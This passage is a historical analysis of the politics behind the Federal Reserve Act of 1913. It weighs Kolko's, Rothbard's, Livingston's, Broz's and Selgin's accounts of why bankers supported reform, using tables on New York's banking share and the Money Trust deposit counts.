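Warburg thought the Aldrich Plan and the Federal Reserve Act were versions of one idea. In his parallel columns he marked many clauses as the same apart from necessary changes. Some of these matches prove little, such as the corporate seal and the right to sue, which the National Bank Act also gave to any national bank. The rules on lending are much better evidence. Both texts admit paper "issued or drawn for agricultural, industrial, or commercial purposes," exclude loans for holding stocks, and cap one borrower's paper at 10 percent of a bank's capital and surplus. Glass said his committee had felt free to take any provision of the Aldrich Plan that suited a regional system.

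Selgin also stresses the resemblance, but as a criticism. In the Cato Institute's *New York's Bank*, he argues that many of the features of the Aldrich plan that served the big New York banks passed into the Act. The texts of the Aldrich bill and the Act support this on foreign business, which both encouraged, and on domestic branches, which neither let national banks open. They do not support it on bankers' balances, because the Aldrich bill let banks keep counting them as reserves and the Act phased this out.

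Other writers see a break between the two plans. An article in Financial History (2016) calls it a mistake to trace the Federal Reserve's governance to Jekyll Island, because the elections of 1910 and 1912 moved power from the Republicans to the Democrats. Richard McCulley, in a history of banking politics in the period, also rejects the view that bankers steered reform through obedient or naive politicians. He emphasizes conflict between regions and parties.

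The Commission's report is the best evidence that the Act differed in kind from the Commission's plan, since the Commission argued against several things the Democrats went on to do. It warned that letting the president appoint all the directors would make the association "a political machine." It rejected separate regional bodies as a "headless aggregation" and held that issuing money directly had always ended in disaster for governments. The Act created a board appointed by the president, separate regional banks and notes that were debts of the United States.

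The regional structure mattered less than the Commission feared, because the Act placed the Federal Reserve Board over the Reserve Banks. Warburg recalled Glass complaining that the Board was not forcing the Reserve Banks to do what he wanted. When Warburg replied that the Board had no such power and asked whether using it would not make the system a central bank, Glass swore and told him that it was one.

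## Did big banks use the Act to regain lost business?

The historian Gabriel Kolko cared far more about whether the Act served the big banks than about how much of the Aldrich bill it copied. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), he argued that it did serve them. In his account, banking had been spreading away from New York for decades and the big banks could not stop this by competing, so they turned to the federal government. He saw most of their complaints about the bill in 1913 as bargaining.

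### Political capitalism

Kolko argued that business leaders sought federal regulation between 1900 and the First World War and largely got what they wanted. When he wrote, most historians described those years as the time when the federal government began to restrain big business. In Kolko's account, the great mergers around 1900 had mostly failed to give companies control of their markets, and new competitors kept appearing. Business leaders could not end this competition themselves, so they asked Washington to do it.

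Kolko called this political capitalism, the use of politics to make business stable, predictable and secure. In a stable and predictable industry, companies could plan ahead without fear of price wars or sudden slumps. Security meant safety from political attack, and federal regulation could provide it by protecting companies from state governments, which were closer to angry local voters. Kolko admitted that nobody used the term at the time and that businessmen often backed whatever suited them at the moment.

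He called a law conservative if it left existing power and social relations in place. By that measure, a law that ended panics for everybody would still be a victory for bankers if the same men went on running the banks. So even if he is right about 1913, he has shown only that the banks sought the Act, which could still have left the public better off.

### New York's share before and after the Act

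New York's new competitors mostly held state charters. A national bank needed $50,000 in capital, or $25,000 after 1900, and could not open a savings department or lend on real estate. Several important states, meanwhile, relaxed their banking laws in the 1890s. National banks also could not lend more than a tenth of their capital to one borrower. According to Kolko, only twelve banks in 1912 could lend a single company more than $1 million. Large companies therefore borrowed from several banks or funded growth from profits, which supplied about 70 percent of manufacturers' new funds between 1900 and 1910. As early as 1888, the New York banker Henry Clews saw "symptoms of positive decadence" in the city's position.

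The table gives New York's share before and after the Act. The October 1913 figure is calculated from official returns that Westerfield printed in *Banking Principles and Practice*.

| New York's share of | Before the Act | After the Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All check clearings in the country | 76% in 1882, 57% in 1913 | No figure | Kolko |
| The country's banking resources | 23% in 1902, 18% in 1912 | No figure | Henry Davison of J. P. Morgan and Co., quoted by Kolko |
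| Deposits in New York, Chicago and St. Louis combined | 84% in 1880, 67% in 1910, 69% in October 1913 | No figure | Kolko; Westerfield for 1913 |
| Bankers' balances in the whole country | About 35% around 1907 | 53.6% in 1915, 52.7% in 1928 | Selgin for 1907; Kolko for 1915 and 1928 |

The first two rows show a clear decline, but a smaller share of a fast-growing country's banking need not mean less business. Most of the new banks were also small. Between 1896 and 1913, banks without national charters grew from 61 to 71 percent of all banks, but only from 54 to 57 percent of banking resources. Many of them kept deposits in New York, so they were the big banks' customers as well as their competitors. "We love the country bankers," one New York banker said, "but they are the masters of the situation." New York banks disliked how much they had to offer to attract these deposits.

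The three-city figures are the most useful because they track a single measure until shortly before Congress passed the Act. Chicago and St. Louis gained much ground on New York after Congress allowed them to become central reserve cities in 1887. But in October 1913 the New York banks held $1,356 million of the $1,956 million deposited in the three cities, a slightly larger share than in 1910. The increase is small enough that it may only reflect the time of year, but New York seems to have stopped losing share to its two main rivals before the Act could have had any effect.

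Kolko claims that the Act reversed New York's decline, but his figures, for 1915 and 1928, are nearly equal and so show stability. Showing a reversal would require a comparable figure from before 1914, and the nearest candidate is Selgin's 35 percent for about 1907. If Kolko and Selgin counted the same balances, New York's share rose by half in eight years, a much bigger recovery than Kolko claimed. The Act can't explain much of such a rise, because the Reserve Banks opened only in November 1914 and by 1915 the European war was bringing gold and loan business to New York. The two estimates probably cover different sets of balances, in which case Kolko has no comparable figure from before the Act.

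The Act was also badly designed for winning these balances back, because it phased out their use as legal reserves. Mary O'Sullivan (2019), in *Past Meets Present in Policymaking*, adds that the Act was meant to make trading in short-term trade debts, rather than New York call loans, the center of the country's money market. Jaremski and Wheelock (2019), in *The Founding of the Federal Reserve*, found that banks formed ties with correspondents in cities with Federal Reserve offices, which at first made the network less concentrated.

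New York did well in the 1920s anyway. According to *Arguments in the Negative*, out-of-town banks had more money on call there in 1929 than at any time before the Federal Reserve existed, although many supporters of the system had expected it to prevent this. The comparison is in dollars, and the country had far more dollars in 1929 than in 1913. But banks evidently kept sending money to New York after the law stopped rewarding them for it, probably because New York still paid interest and had the stock market.

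### Why did the banks turn to Washington?

Kolko has good evidence that the big New York banks tried to hold back their competitors and failed. When the Clearing House tried to impose reserve rules on the trust companies in 1903, seventeen of them left. The Morgan firm then backed its own trust company, Bankers Trust, and some national banks set up corporations to buy state banks. But the big banks recovered some of their lost business without a new law. In the panic of 1907 the trust companies lost over a third of their deposits while the city's national banks gained deposits, and the seventeen companies had rejoined the Clearing House by 1912.

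He largely infers the bankers' motive from their circumstances. In the statements he quotes, the reformers talked about elastic currency, pooled reserves and the danger of another crisis, but said little about winning back deposits. They might have kept quiet about that motive, but the timing also fits it badly. New York had been losing ground since the 1880s, yet its biggest banks were still resisting reform in 1903 and changed sides only between 1906 and 1908. When the American Bankers Association met in Atlantic City in September 1907, a month before the panic, only about 150 of the 2,000 members present attended the session on financial reform. Most of those who stayed away were not New York bankers, but a slow loss of business had clearly not made reform urgent to the profession.

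Chicago is a bigger problem for the theory. Forgan and Reynolds both wanted a central reserve, but their banks had gained from New York's decline, so they cannot have been trying to regain lost business. Reynolds told the Pujo committee that the concentration of credit had gone far enough to be "a menace." Kolko treats this remark as a popular jab at Wall Street. Both men had large balances from country banks to protect, and a fear of panics would explain their position just as well.

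Kolko's best evidence of New York's hopes comes from after the Act. In June 1915 Benjamin Strong, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote that his work would be worthwhile if the system overcame the country's prejudice against New York and its bankers. That fits "security" in Kolko's sense. In April 1916 Carter Glass told a Washington audience that the Act's drafters had never meant to harm the "rightful prestige" of New York and had hoped the city would replace London as the world's financial center. Glass was defending his law during a wartime boom and may have remembered the aims of 1913 as friendlier to New York than they were. But his speech does show that he wasn't trying to ruin New York.

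### Was the opposition a bluff?

Kolko's argument depends more than he acknowledges on the bankers' opposition being a bluff. He notes that the amendments bankers proposed in Chicago in August 1913 would have decentralized banking, the opposite of what he thinks the big bankers wanted. He explains this by calling the amendments largely a maneuver. If the delegates meant what they proposed, they did not want the centralized system he describes.

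His claim is very hard to refute as he states it, because he interprets bankers' praise for the bill as support and their attacks as attempts to get a better one. But bankers who were bluffing should have behaved differently from those who really opposed the bill, and the record allows some checks.

If the bill's critics were bluffing, they should have been friendlier to it in private than in public, at least with people they weren't bargaining with. The letters to Glass can't settle this, because they were bargaining with him. Warburg privately praised the finished law to Laughlin, which supports Kolko. But Aldrich attacked the bill as bitterly in a letter to Taft as he did in public, and Vanderlip had wondered since July whether the bankers might be better off with no law.

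If the bankers' opposition was a bluff, they should also have dropped it when the bill was about to fail. Hepburn, Reynolds and Wexler did so in December 1913, when they helped save the bill in the Senate even though Wilson had refused the bankers' main demand, seats for banks on the Board. Reynolds and Wexler had also told the Senate committee that they would prefer fewer regions but that twelve would be better than the existing system. This is the strongest evidence for Kolko's reading, though it concerns only three men.

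Divisions among the bankers are mixed evidence on whether their opposition was a bluff. When Forgan called for outright opposition, the Chicago delegates stopped him. They had little reason to do so if he was bluffing too, so they may have feared that he meant it. Yet he congratulated Glass when the bill passed.

Kolko also points out that banks with three quarters of all national bank capital had applied to join the system within a month of the Act's passage. But a national bank that stayed out had to give up its charter, so many might have joined a system they disliked. State banks and trust companies had a free choice, and four times as many of them applied for national charters as in the same period a year earlier. That would be better evidence if Kolko gave the numbers, since a fourfold increase could still mean very few banks.

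The bluff theory therefore fits Hepburn, Reynolds and Wexler but not Aldrich, and it fits Vanderlip poorly. Kolko himself says that a few bankers were willing to work for the bill's defeat. There is hardly any evidence of the private views of the country bankers who condemned the bill in Boston.

### Rothbard's cartel

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard built an economic theory on Kolko's history in *The Federal Reserve as a Cartelization Device* (1984). A cartel is an agreement among competitors not to compete, and it tends to break down because each member can gain by cheating. Rothbard argued that banks wanted to lend more than competition allowed, and that a central bank let them all do so together.

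If one bank lends an extra $100,000, its borrowers pay people who use other banks, and those banks soon demand $100,000 in cash from it. Fear of losing cash this way keeps each bank cautious. If all banks expanded at the same pace, their claims on each other would mostly cancel out, but no private agreement could hold them to it. A central bank solves this problem by supplying cash to them all. Rothbard interprets bankers' complaints about an "inelastic" currency to mean that they could not inflate money and credit, especially in a recession.

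The Act's cut in reserve requirements supports Rothbard, since it allowed banks to lend more on the same cash. But his translation confuses creating more money with exchanging deposits for notes. When a farmer turns a $100 deposit into $100 in notes to pay harvest wages, the public has no more money than before. Reformers wanted banks to be able to make this exchange without calling in loans. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, whose 1963 book is the standard history of American money, thought the difficulty was real. Rothbard concedes this in a footnote, but says that a return to the decentralized banking that existed before the Civil War would also have removed it.

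His cartel is also odd because most cartels restrict output to raise prices, while this one would expand credit and make borrowing cheaper, at least for a while. It could not keep out new members either, because the Act did not limit the number of banks. Stigler's theory would lead us to look first for benefits such as higher prices and limits on entry.

Rothbard also traces the reformers' family and business ties. Aldrich, for example, was the father-in-law of John D. Rockefeller Jr., and Rothbard calls him "Rockefeller's man in the Senate." Such ties show who could get a hearing, but they are weak evidence of who decided a bill's contents. Rothbard's favorite witness is Edward Hurley of the Federal Trade Commission, who told a meeting of advertisers in December 1915 that the railroads and shippers had the Interstate Commerce Commission, farmers had the Agriculture Department and bankers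 had the Federal Reserve Board. This remark also calls for caution, because Hurley was promoting his own agency as a friend of business. He also listed shippers, who were the railroads' customers and wanted lower rates, so his remark doesn't show that each agency belonged to one industry.

### Livingston's business class

The historian James Livingston offered a broader explanation in his 1986 book on the origins of the Federal Reserve, arguing that the campaign for banking reform helped create a business class. In the 1890s the bankers, corporate managers, economists and editors who wanted a new currency came from different cities and industries and had no common program. By working together, from the Indianapolis convention of 1897 onward, they came to see their shared interest in an economy of large corporations and learned to present it as the national interest. On this view the Act could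 be their victory even though Democrats wrote it, because by 1913 their ideas had set the terms of the debate.

This explains some things that Kolko's theory does not. Chicago bankers and Midwestern merchants had no lost New York business to recover, but they could share a general interest in a stable corporate economy. It also explains why the reformers spent so much effort on pamphlets, speeches and newspaper editors when they could have gone straight to Congress.

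The small number of people who took part is harder to explain. Kolko found that most businessmen hardly cared about banking reform, and that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie feared reforms of any kind. Theodore Roosevelt complained in 1903 that he could not get "anything like unity of judgment" from financiers. The few hundred active reformers may have been the leaders of a class that was still forming, or they may equally have been a well-connected group with a good cause and enough money to promote it.

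### Kolko's evidence

Two free-market writers, Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, have made the sharpest attack on Kolko's use of sources. In *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* (2013), they credit him with overturning the simple story of public-spirited reformers taming big business, but they find his evidence "surprisingly weak." In a 2015 Econlib article, they checked several of his quotations against the originals.

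Carnegie was writing about monopoly, and wanted the government to restrain monopoly prices, when he wrote that only government control would "properly solve the problem." Kolko presented the statement as a response to price competition in steel. Kolko also quoted Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' agreements to share traffic. In 1882 Fink told a House committee what the government should do first if it had to act. Kolko left out the words that made the statement conditional, so it read as a request for immediate legislation. On the next page of his testimony, Fink said it would be much better for the government not to interfere yet, and perhaps not ever.

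Bradley and Donway also accused Kolko of doctoring a quotation from the railroad owner James J. Hill, but later withdrew the charge. They had compared his version with a 1902 book in which Hill's sentence had an extra word, but Kolko had correctly quoted a 1901 magazine. They still maintain that he misled readers by cutting the sentence's subject and verb.

These cases concern railroads, steel and Hill's remarks on trusts, so they are a reason to check Kolko's chapters on banking but do not refute them. Many of the letters he quotes there also appear in Glass's memoir, so readers can compare them. Kolko does make at least one clear mistake. He writes that the Aldrich bill ignored farm credit, but it let banks sell loans made for agricultural purposes. The mistake weakens his own case because it makes the Aldrich bill and the Act look less alike than they were.

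Another of their arguments matters more for banking. Businessmen often proposed regulation because they feared something worse, a threat the historian Thomas McCraw called "the gun behind the door." Econlib's example is Charles Francis Adams Jr., president of the Union Pacific Railroad. In 1885 he asked senators for a commission that could only investigate and publish its findings. When they made clear this was too little, he accepted minor restrictions and advised them to build up the commission's powers slowly. Kolko presents Adams as a cynic who wanted an agency the railroads could use.

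The bankers of 1913 were in a similar position. They rallied to Glass in June when McAdoo proposed a bank inside the Treasury, and in October Glass warned them that a law written after the next panic would be "far more radical" than his. Kolko reports all this, and his idea of security allows for it. But his account of 1913 contains more evidence that bankers accepted the law to avoid a worse one than that they sought it to recover lost customers.

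### Readers on the left and the right

Economists also came to the view that industries seek their own regulation, after Stigler set out a general theory of it in 1971. In 1974 Posner accepted the argument of Kolko's next book, *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), that railroads had supported the Interstate Commerce Act. But he rejected the Marxist reasoning that big business controls society's institutions and must therefore control regulation, because much regulation serves small businesses and labor unions. This is a fair objection to Kolko's statement that leaders of the regulated industry "invariably" controlled regulation. In banking, for instance, small country banks preserved the ban on branches that some big-city bankers had wanted to lift.

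The New Left, the radical movement of the 1960s, used Kolko's book to argue against liberals that if the reforms of the Progressive Era had served corporations, more reform of the same kind would not bring them under democratic control. Libertarians instead used it to argue that free markets did not lead to monopoly, because competition had been growing around 1900 and big companies had needed the government to contain it. Rothbard, who was looking for allies on the New Left in the 1960s, was among the first to praise the book for this. *Gabriel Kolko, RIP*, an obituary in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls it the Kolko book that libertarians most love to cite. History News Network's *What New Left History Gave Us* describes a similar tribute from Timothy Carney, a libertarian columnist at the *Washington Examiner*.

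Kolko did not welcome this at first. In 1973, when *Reason* was listing professors whose courses might interest libertarian students, he replied that he had no sympathy with "the quaint irrelevancy called 'free market' economics." He thought governments always act on somebody's behalf, and some interests gain even when governments leave the economy alone. Removing a regulation would change who benefited without ending the favoritism. According to *Reason*, he later spoke well of some libertarian scholarship, and by 2006 he had given up on socialism too, though he considered capitalist theories "no less erroneous."

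## Why did the New York banks want reform?

Kolko's theory of lost market share fits the big New York banks badly. Yet New York bankers drafted most of the Aldrich Plan, and their banks paid for much of the campaign behind it. Their support needs explaining, because a bank that contributed nothing would have benefited just as much from an end to panics.

### The free-rider problem

Economists call this the free-rider problem. It arises with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the example of cleaner cars. If every driver paid a little extra for one, everybody would breathe better air. But each driver can keep the money and still breathe the air the others paid for.

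Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending panics would be worth $100 million to the country, and that one large New York bank would receive $200,000 of that. If the campaign to persuade Congress would cost the bank $300,000, it would lose $100,000 by paying for it. The bank therefore does nothing, and the country goes without a reform worth hundreds of times the cost of the campaign.

If the same reform would also bring the bank $250,000 of new business, its total gain would rise to $450,000, so it would pay the $300,000 and come out $150,000 ahead. Everybody else would get the end of panics for free. The economist Mancur Olson had a related idea in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where he described the lobbying of large groups as a "by-product" of other things they do for their members.

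A bank with a big enough stake would have reason to fund the campaign even without the new business. If its share of the public benefit were $400,000, it would gain by paying for the whole campaign, although it would still prefer that another bank paid. Stigler (1974), in *Free Riders and Collective Action*, thought such cases were common. Firms in an industry usually have unequal stakes, so many have good reason to contribute something, and he preferred to call this a "cheap rider" problem.

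### Broz's answer: an international dollar

Broz argues that the New York banks campaigned for a central bank because they wanted foreigners to use the dollar. He calls this a "joint products" explanation, since one reform supplies both a public good and a private one. It works only under three conditions:

1. The reform must provide a public good to some definite group of people, so that there is a free-rider problem to solve.
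2. A smaller number of people within that group must expect a private benefit as well.
3. Nobody can obtain the private benefit without also providing the public one.

Broz treats an end to panics and autumn credit squeezes as the public good, shared by nearly everyone in the country. To explain the private benefit, he starts with the puzzle of why the dollar was used so little in world trade. In 1913 the United States exported almost as much as Britain, and since the 1890s it had often lent more abroad than it borrowed, so foreigners had good reasons to want dollars. Yet merchants settled most world trade, including most American trade, in British pounds. The only foreign holdings of dollars that Broz could identify for 1913 were $142 million held by Canadian banks.

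Broz blames American banking law, particularly the lack of banker's acceptances. Suppose a New York merchant buys coffee from a grower in Brazil. The grower wants the money when the ship sails, but the merchant wants to pay three months later, after selling the coffee. A London bank can "accept" a bill for the price, which means it promises to pay whoever holds the bill in three months. The grower immediately sells the bill, for slightly less than its face value, to an investor who trusts the bank but doesn't know the merchant. When the bill comes due, the merchant pays the bank and the bank pays the investor. The bank earns a commission, and the transaction is in pounds.

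American national banks could not accept bills, because the National Banking Acts did not expressly allow it and the courts repeatedly refused to permit it. New York's spare cash went into call loans to stockbrokers, which suited foreign investors much less than bills did. Interest rates support Broz's view that the fault lay in the short-term market. From 1882 on, the American government nearly always borrowed long-term more cheaply than the British government, but short-term loans usually cost more in New York than in London.

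If merchants and investors abroad began to use dollar-denominated bills, American banks would earn the commissions, fees for investing foreigners' money, and interest on a larger volume of lending. Economists call these profits "denomination rents". A country bank in Iowa would receive almost none of them, because a few large firms in New York handled nearly all the foreign business. Broz first set out this argument at length in the 1997 book *The International Origins of the Federal Reserve System*. In a review of the book, Frieden (1998) adds that exporters of complex manufactured goods also stood to gain.

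### What the bankers said about the dollar

Much of Broz's evidence comes from Paul Warburg, who compared American short-term markets to those of Europe under the Medicis. Warburg complained that the United States paid an "annual tribute to Europe" in commissions on accepted bills, which ran "into the millions." Lawrence Jacobs of National City Bank wrote in 1910 that New York could have no market in such bills until American banks were allowed to accept them.

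National City Bank later estimated that English banks had earned $150 million a year just from financing American exports. This figure is hard to believe because it equals 6 percent of the value of all U.S. exports in 1913, far more than a bank would normally charge to guarantee a three-month bill. Warburg's "millions" are more plausible and would still have been worth having.

Better evidence comes from a critic, Senator Joseph Bristow of Kansas, who complained during the Senate hearings of 1913 that most of the experts were "more interested in the foreign banking business than in our domestic banking business." Broz traces Bristow's puzzlement to the testimony of four men, including Frank Vanderlip and the journalist Charles Conant. The senators had little interest in foreign bills, so the witnesses' emphasis on them suggests that they wanted more than an end to panics.

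Warburg and Jacobs, though, were writing for publication. A banker who wanted merchants to support a central bank had good reason to talk about tribute paid to Europe, whatever his own motive. Their articles show that they understood the private benefit, but not how much it motivated them.

The theory also has a gap. Broz says that the private benefit must depend on taking part in the campaign. But once Congress had changed the law, any New York bank could have accepted bills in dollars, even one that had contributed no money. The free-rider problem would therefore have returned on a smaller scale, among the New York banks.

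The New York banks seem to have shared the cost of the reform campaign through the Clearing House. The National Citizens' League planned to spend $500,000, of which it expected $300,000 from the New York clearing house and $100,000 from Chicago's. A committee in New York then charged each bank 32 cents for every $1,000 of its capital and surplus, so a bank with $50 million would have paid $16,000. At that rate, the members would have needed over $900 million in combined capital and surplus to raise the full $300,000, so this may have been one of several payments.

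These sums weaken Broz's premise that the prospect of ending panics could not have motivated the banks by itself. A very large bank could justify spending $16,000, or even several times that, to prevent another panic like that of 1907, without expecting large foreign commissions. The years of work that Warburg and a few others put into the campaign were probably a greater sacrifice than the money, and the free-rider problem was more serious for them.

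### Could they have bought it separately?

Broz's third condition answers an objection that he credits to Stigler's 1974 article and a later one by Robert Sugden. In the invented example, the bank spent $300,000 on the whole reform and came out $150,000 ahead. If it could instead have gained the $250,000 of new business by spending $50,000 on a small amendment that let national banks accept bills, it would have come out $200,000 ahead. It would therefore have chosen the amendment and done nothing about the panics.

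Broz replies that such an amendment would have achieved very little. Foreigners would hold bills payable in dollars only if they could sell them at any time, even in a panic, when every private buyer wanted cash. In London, dealers could take their bills to the Bank of England as a last resort. New York needed a similar institution, and one with enough cash to buy bills in a panic could also rescue American banks. Warburg said, "No law can create a discount market without a central reserve." *The Discount System in Europe*, published by the National Monetary Commission, also linked the two benefits, describing the events of 1907 as a victory for central banks and for the market in bills that they supported.

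Foreign bankers worried about New York's instability. Phenomenal World's *The Imperial Fed* (2023) describes how Mexico's finance minister considered keeping a reserve in New York in 1904 to support the peso. A Paris banker objected to including New York in a related loan because its market was "not trustworthy," and Mexico ended up managing the peso through London. Panama did keep its currency reserve in New York before the United States had a central bank, but it owed its existence to the United States and was in no position to choose another financial center.

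The same article shows that people could want an international dollar for reasons other than the banks' profits. Conant thought the country needed a modern monetary authority to compete with other empires. Johnson (2024), in *The Interimperial and Panamerican Origins of the Dollar System*, also stresses that many of the people who promoted American finance abroad took part in reform at home.

Broz's answer to the objection is good but incomplete. He shows that an international dollar required a stable banking system and a buyer of last resort, but not that stability required a central bank. Frieden points out that there were many simpler ways to avoid panics, and Broz does not claim that Congress chose the best one. Still, Broz's theory explains why some bankers would have found the simpler remedies inadequate. Letting thousands of banks issue their own notes might have ended panics, but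 it would not have obliged anyone to buy a foreigner's bills.

Broz argues against Kolko and Rothbard that although the Act let national banks enter the trust business, Congress could have allowed this with a minor amendment to existing law. Many of New York's trust companies also had the same owners as the national banks they competed with. These points count against one version of Kolko's theory, but Kolko was also concerned with the growth of state banks across the country, which no such amendment would have stopped.

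Broz has a different objection to Livingston, who thought that large corporations and their bankers campaigned for reform because panics hurt them most. Broz suspects that panics hurt small firms more, because small firms need banks to pay one another, while a company that mines its own ore and makes its own steel settles many transactions internally. His guess is reasonable, but he gives no figures, and a steel company still had to find cash to pay its workers when the banks suspended payments.

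Broz also sets aside the question of who would control the new system. Bankers fought harder over control than over anything else in 1913, and only a few were ready to give way. One was Vanderlip, who in October proposed a central bank entirely under government control. He may have cared most about having one strong institution behind the dollar, but his proposal makes equal sense if he cared most about preventing panics.

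### Banks lose in panics too

The simplest explanation is that bankers wanted to end panics because panics endangered banks. Humpage, for instance, traces the calls for reform to risky developments in the structure of banking. But the biggest New York banks may not have lost money from panics. The economist Glen Donaldson has argued that they earned unusually high returns by lending scarce cash in a crisis.

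In February 1907 James Stillman, then head of National City Bank, told Vanderlip that the bank should enter the autumn "ridiculously strong and liquid." If it had money to help its customers after the trust companies had suspended, he wrote, it would have all the business it wanted for years.

Moen and Tallman (1999), in *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank*, explain why New York bankers changed their minds. The runs of 1873 and 1893 had mainly struck members of the Clearing House, which knew their finances and could lend to the sound ones. By 1907 the trust companies had roughly tripled in size in eleven years and held $1.2 billion of assets, nearly as much as the city's national banks. Most were outside the Clearing House, so nobody could quickly tell which were solvent. During the panic their loans fell by nearly 37 percent, while the national banks' loans rose by over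 8 percent. The national banks might have welcomed a panic that hurt only careless rivals, but the trust companies had grown large enough to bring down the whole market.

Warburg told a story that fits this account. In 1903 Stillman came to his desk to ask about his paper on central banking, and said, "Why not leave things alone?" Warburg answered that when the next panic came, Stillman would wish his responsibilities were smaller. During the 1907 panic Stillman came back and asked for the paper. Warburg published the story in 1930 and it flatters him, so the dialogue may be embellished. But Stillman's letter of February 1907 confirms that he had once been relaxed about panics.

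The New York banks first tried to deal with the trust companies through state law. In 1906 New York required trust companies to hold a 15 percent reserve, but only a third of it had to be vault cash. Even after the panic, the national banks lacked the political support for a stricter rule. In 1911 Vanderlip wrote to Stillman that it was "obviously absurd" to leave things as they were. Early drafts of the Aldrich Plan would have brought every state bank and trust company under central regulation, and Vanderlip was badly disappointed when this provision disappeared.

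Chicago's larger trust companies, unlike New York's, already belonged to the clearing house, so its bankers had less to fear from institutions outside it. Moen and Tallman report that the Chicago banker James Forgan consistently preferred to extend the clearing houses' work over a wider area instead of creating a central bank.

The desire to control trust companies explains the New York banks' support for reform much better in 1908 than in 1913. The trust companies that had left the New York Clearing House were back by 1912, so the problem that had frightened the bankers was already smaller. Neither the final Aldrich bill nor the Federal Reserve Act forced trust companies to join. If controlling them had been the main purpose, the New York banks should have lost interest in reform by then, but some were still working for it in December 1913. Country banks could still drain New York of cash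 in the autumn, which was a reason to want a central bank regardless of what the trust companies did.

### Selgin: keeping the country's reserves in New York

The banks could have wanted to end panics while also protecting their own business. In the Cato Institute paper, Selgin argues that they wanted only as much stability as they could have without losing their correspondent business, which was handling other banks' money. He thinks this is why they passed over two remedies that might have worked better and cost less.

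Two possible reforms, branch banking and asset currency, threatened the deposits on which the largest New York banks depended. Many Canadian banks had offices in New York, so they could lend their spare cash there themselves and take it home for the harvest. An American country bank could not open an office in New York, so it had to leave its money with a New York bank, which lent it out and kept part of the interest. Under asset currency, a country bank could have printed notes against its ordinary loans, and so would have needed to keep less cash in New York for the autumn.

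In October 1913 New York's eight largest banks held more money for other banks ($462.2 million) than for individuals ($361 million). Westerfield gives the official totals for all 36 of the city's national banks as $641 million and $715 million. Assuming that the eight were all national banks, they held 72 percent of the bankers' balances, and the other 28 held about twice as much for individuals as for banks. The correspondent business was therefore concentrated in a few banks, which made it easy for them to act together.

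The New York banks held deposits for country banks, and a central bank that lent to commercial banks without competing for their deposits would protect this business. The Aldrich Plan would have done this, because country banks would still have had good reasons to keep their spare money in New York.

Bankers also appear to have tried to influence Aldrich himself. J. P. Morgan recommended Henry Davison to him as an adviser, and another Morgan partner said in a cable that the aim was to see the firm's interests properly represented. In August 1909 Davison arranged for Aldrich, who was rewriting the banking laws, to buy $50,000 worth of Bankers Trust shares for $40,000. This improper favor shows that the Morgan firm wanted influence, but not how it wanted to use it.

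Selgin's best evidence is that the New York banks fought asset currency bills for years before 1907, at a time when they had no central bank plan to offer instead and economists widely favored asset currency. Sprague, who had no correspondent business to protect, also wanted more limited reforms than a central bank. According to Rockoff, he gave up that position only once the Federal Reserve was established.

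But New York bankers also had arguments against asset currency that did not depend on their deposits. Jacob Schiff thought it unwise, and possibly dangerous, to let six thousand or more banks issue notes on their own credit. Warburg complained that the plans gave no safe way to secure the notes and redeem them in gold. Their firm, Kuhn, Loeb and Co., was an investment bank that did not rely on balances from country banks.

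The Money Trust investigation of 1912 counted how many other banks kept deposits at each of ten leading New York institutions. These counts allow a rough test of Selgin's theory. If the correspondent business drove the campaign for reform, the banks with the most correspondent business should have led it.

| Institution | Banks that kept deposits there | Part in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Hanover National Bank | 4,074 | Nobody at Jekyll Island |
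| Chase National Bank | 3,103 | Hepburn led the American Bankers Association's currency commission |
| National Park Bank | 2,426 | Nobody at Jekyll Island |
| National City Bank | 1,889 | Vanderlip was at Jekyll Island |
| First National Bank | 579 | Davison, who was at Jekyll Island, had been its vice president |
| Bankers Trust Company | 237 | Davison helped to found it, and Strong helped to revise the plan |

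Chase, Hanover and National Park had 62 percent of all the bank depositors counted at the ten institutions, but only Hepburn of Chase took a leading part. This share is of customers, not dollars, and National City held the most money from country banks despite having fewer of them as customers. Hanover and National Park may also have chosen to free ride on the others' work. Even so, the men who wrote the plan came mostly from investment banking and from institutions with few bank depositors, which is not what we would expect from Selgin's theory.

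### Telling the motives apart

The three motives are hard to separate because one institution could serve them all. A central bank that supplied New York with cash in the autumn would reduce the danger of a panic, make dollar bills safer to hold, and let the city's banks keep country deposits with less risk. Selgin quotes the historian Richard McCulley, who describes all three motives at National City Bank. The bank's balances from the interior had doubled between 1900 and 1910, its assets were increasingly tied up in a falling securities market, and instability in New York threatened Vanderlip's plans to expand at home and abroad.

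Vanderlip proposed a central bank in 1906, and Warburg was also arguing for one before the panic of October 1907, so fear caused by the panic cannot have been their original reason. It does seem to have been Stillman's, because he changed his mind only during the panic, while his correspondent business and interest in foreign trade were the same before and after it. Older bankers like Stillman had been able to block reform, so their conversion mattered more than the enthusiasm of younger men.

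The concessions bankers accepted also help show their priorities. Hepburn's bank held deposits from more than three thousand other banks, yet he helped save the 1913 bill, which phased out the use of those deposits as reserves. If protecting them had been the overriding aim, he should have let the bill die. He may have feared that the next Congress would write something worse, but that would mean the correspondent business came second to some other concern.

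The Act also let national banks accept bills from foreign trade and let the Reserve Banks buy them. Neither power was needed to supply country banks with cash at harvest, so Broz is right that somebody wanted an international dollar. But we can't tell from these provisions whether the New York banks would have campaigned for reform without them.

The banks' interest in keeping correspondent deposits conflicted at one point with their wish to rival London. Warburg hoped that a market in bills would draw away the money then flooding into stock market loans. A country bank that could buy a safe bill and sell it at any time would have had less reason to keep a balance in New York. Warburg's plan should therefore have worried a banker who cared only about correspondent deposits, though one who wanted to rival London should have been willing to lose some of them.

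The bankers could have had several of these motives at once, and the importance of each probably varied from man to man. Warburg's writings fit Broz's explanation best, Stillman's conversion fits the fear of panics, and the long resistance to asset currency fits Selgin's explanation. Private letters in which bankers compared these aims would be better evidence than the speeches, but the letters Moen and Tallman quote are mostly about trust companies and cash.

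The banks' motive matters for judging whether their influence harmed the public. If they hoped to take commissions from London, their gain cost American depositors nothing. If they feared panics, they wanted what the public wanted. Only the motive Selgin proposes implies that they steered Congress away from a better remedy. Even then, small country banks also opposed asset currency and branch banking, and they had far more votes.

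## Was the Federal Reserve captured after 1914?

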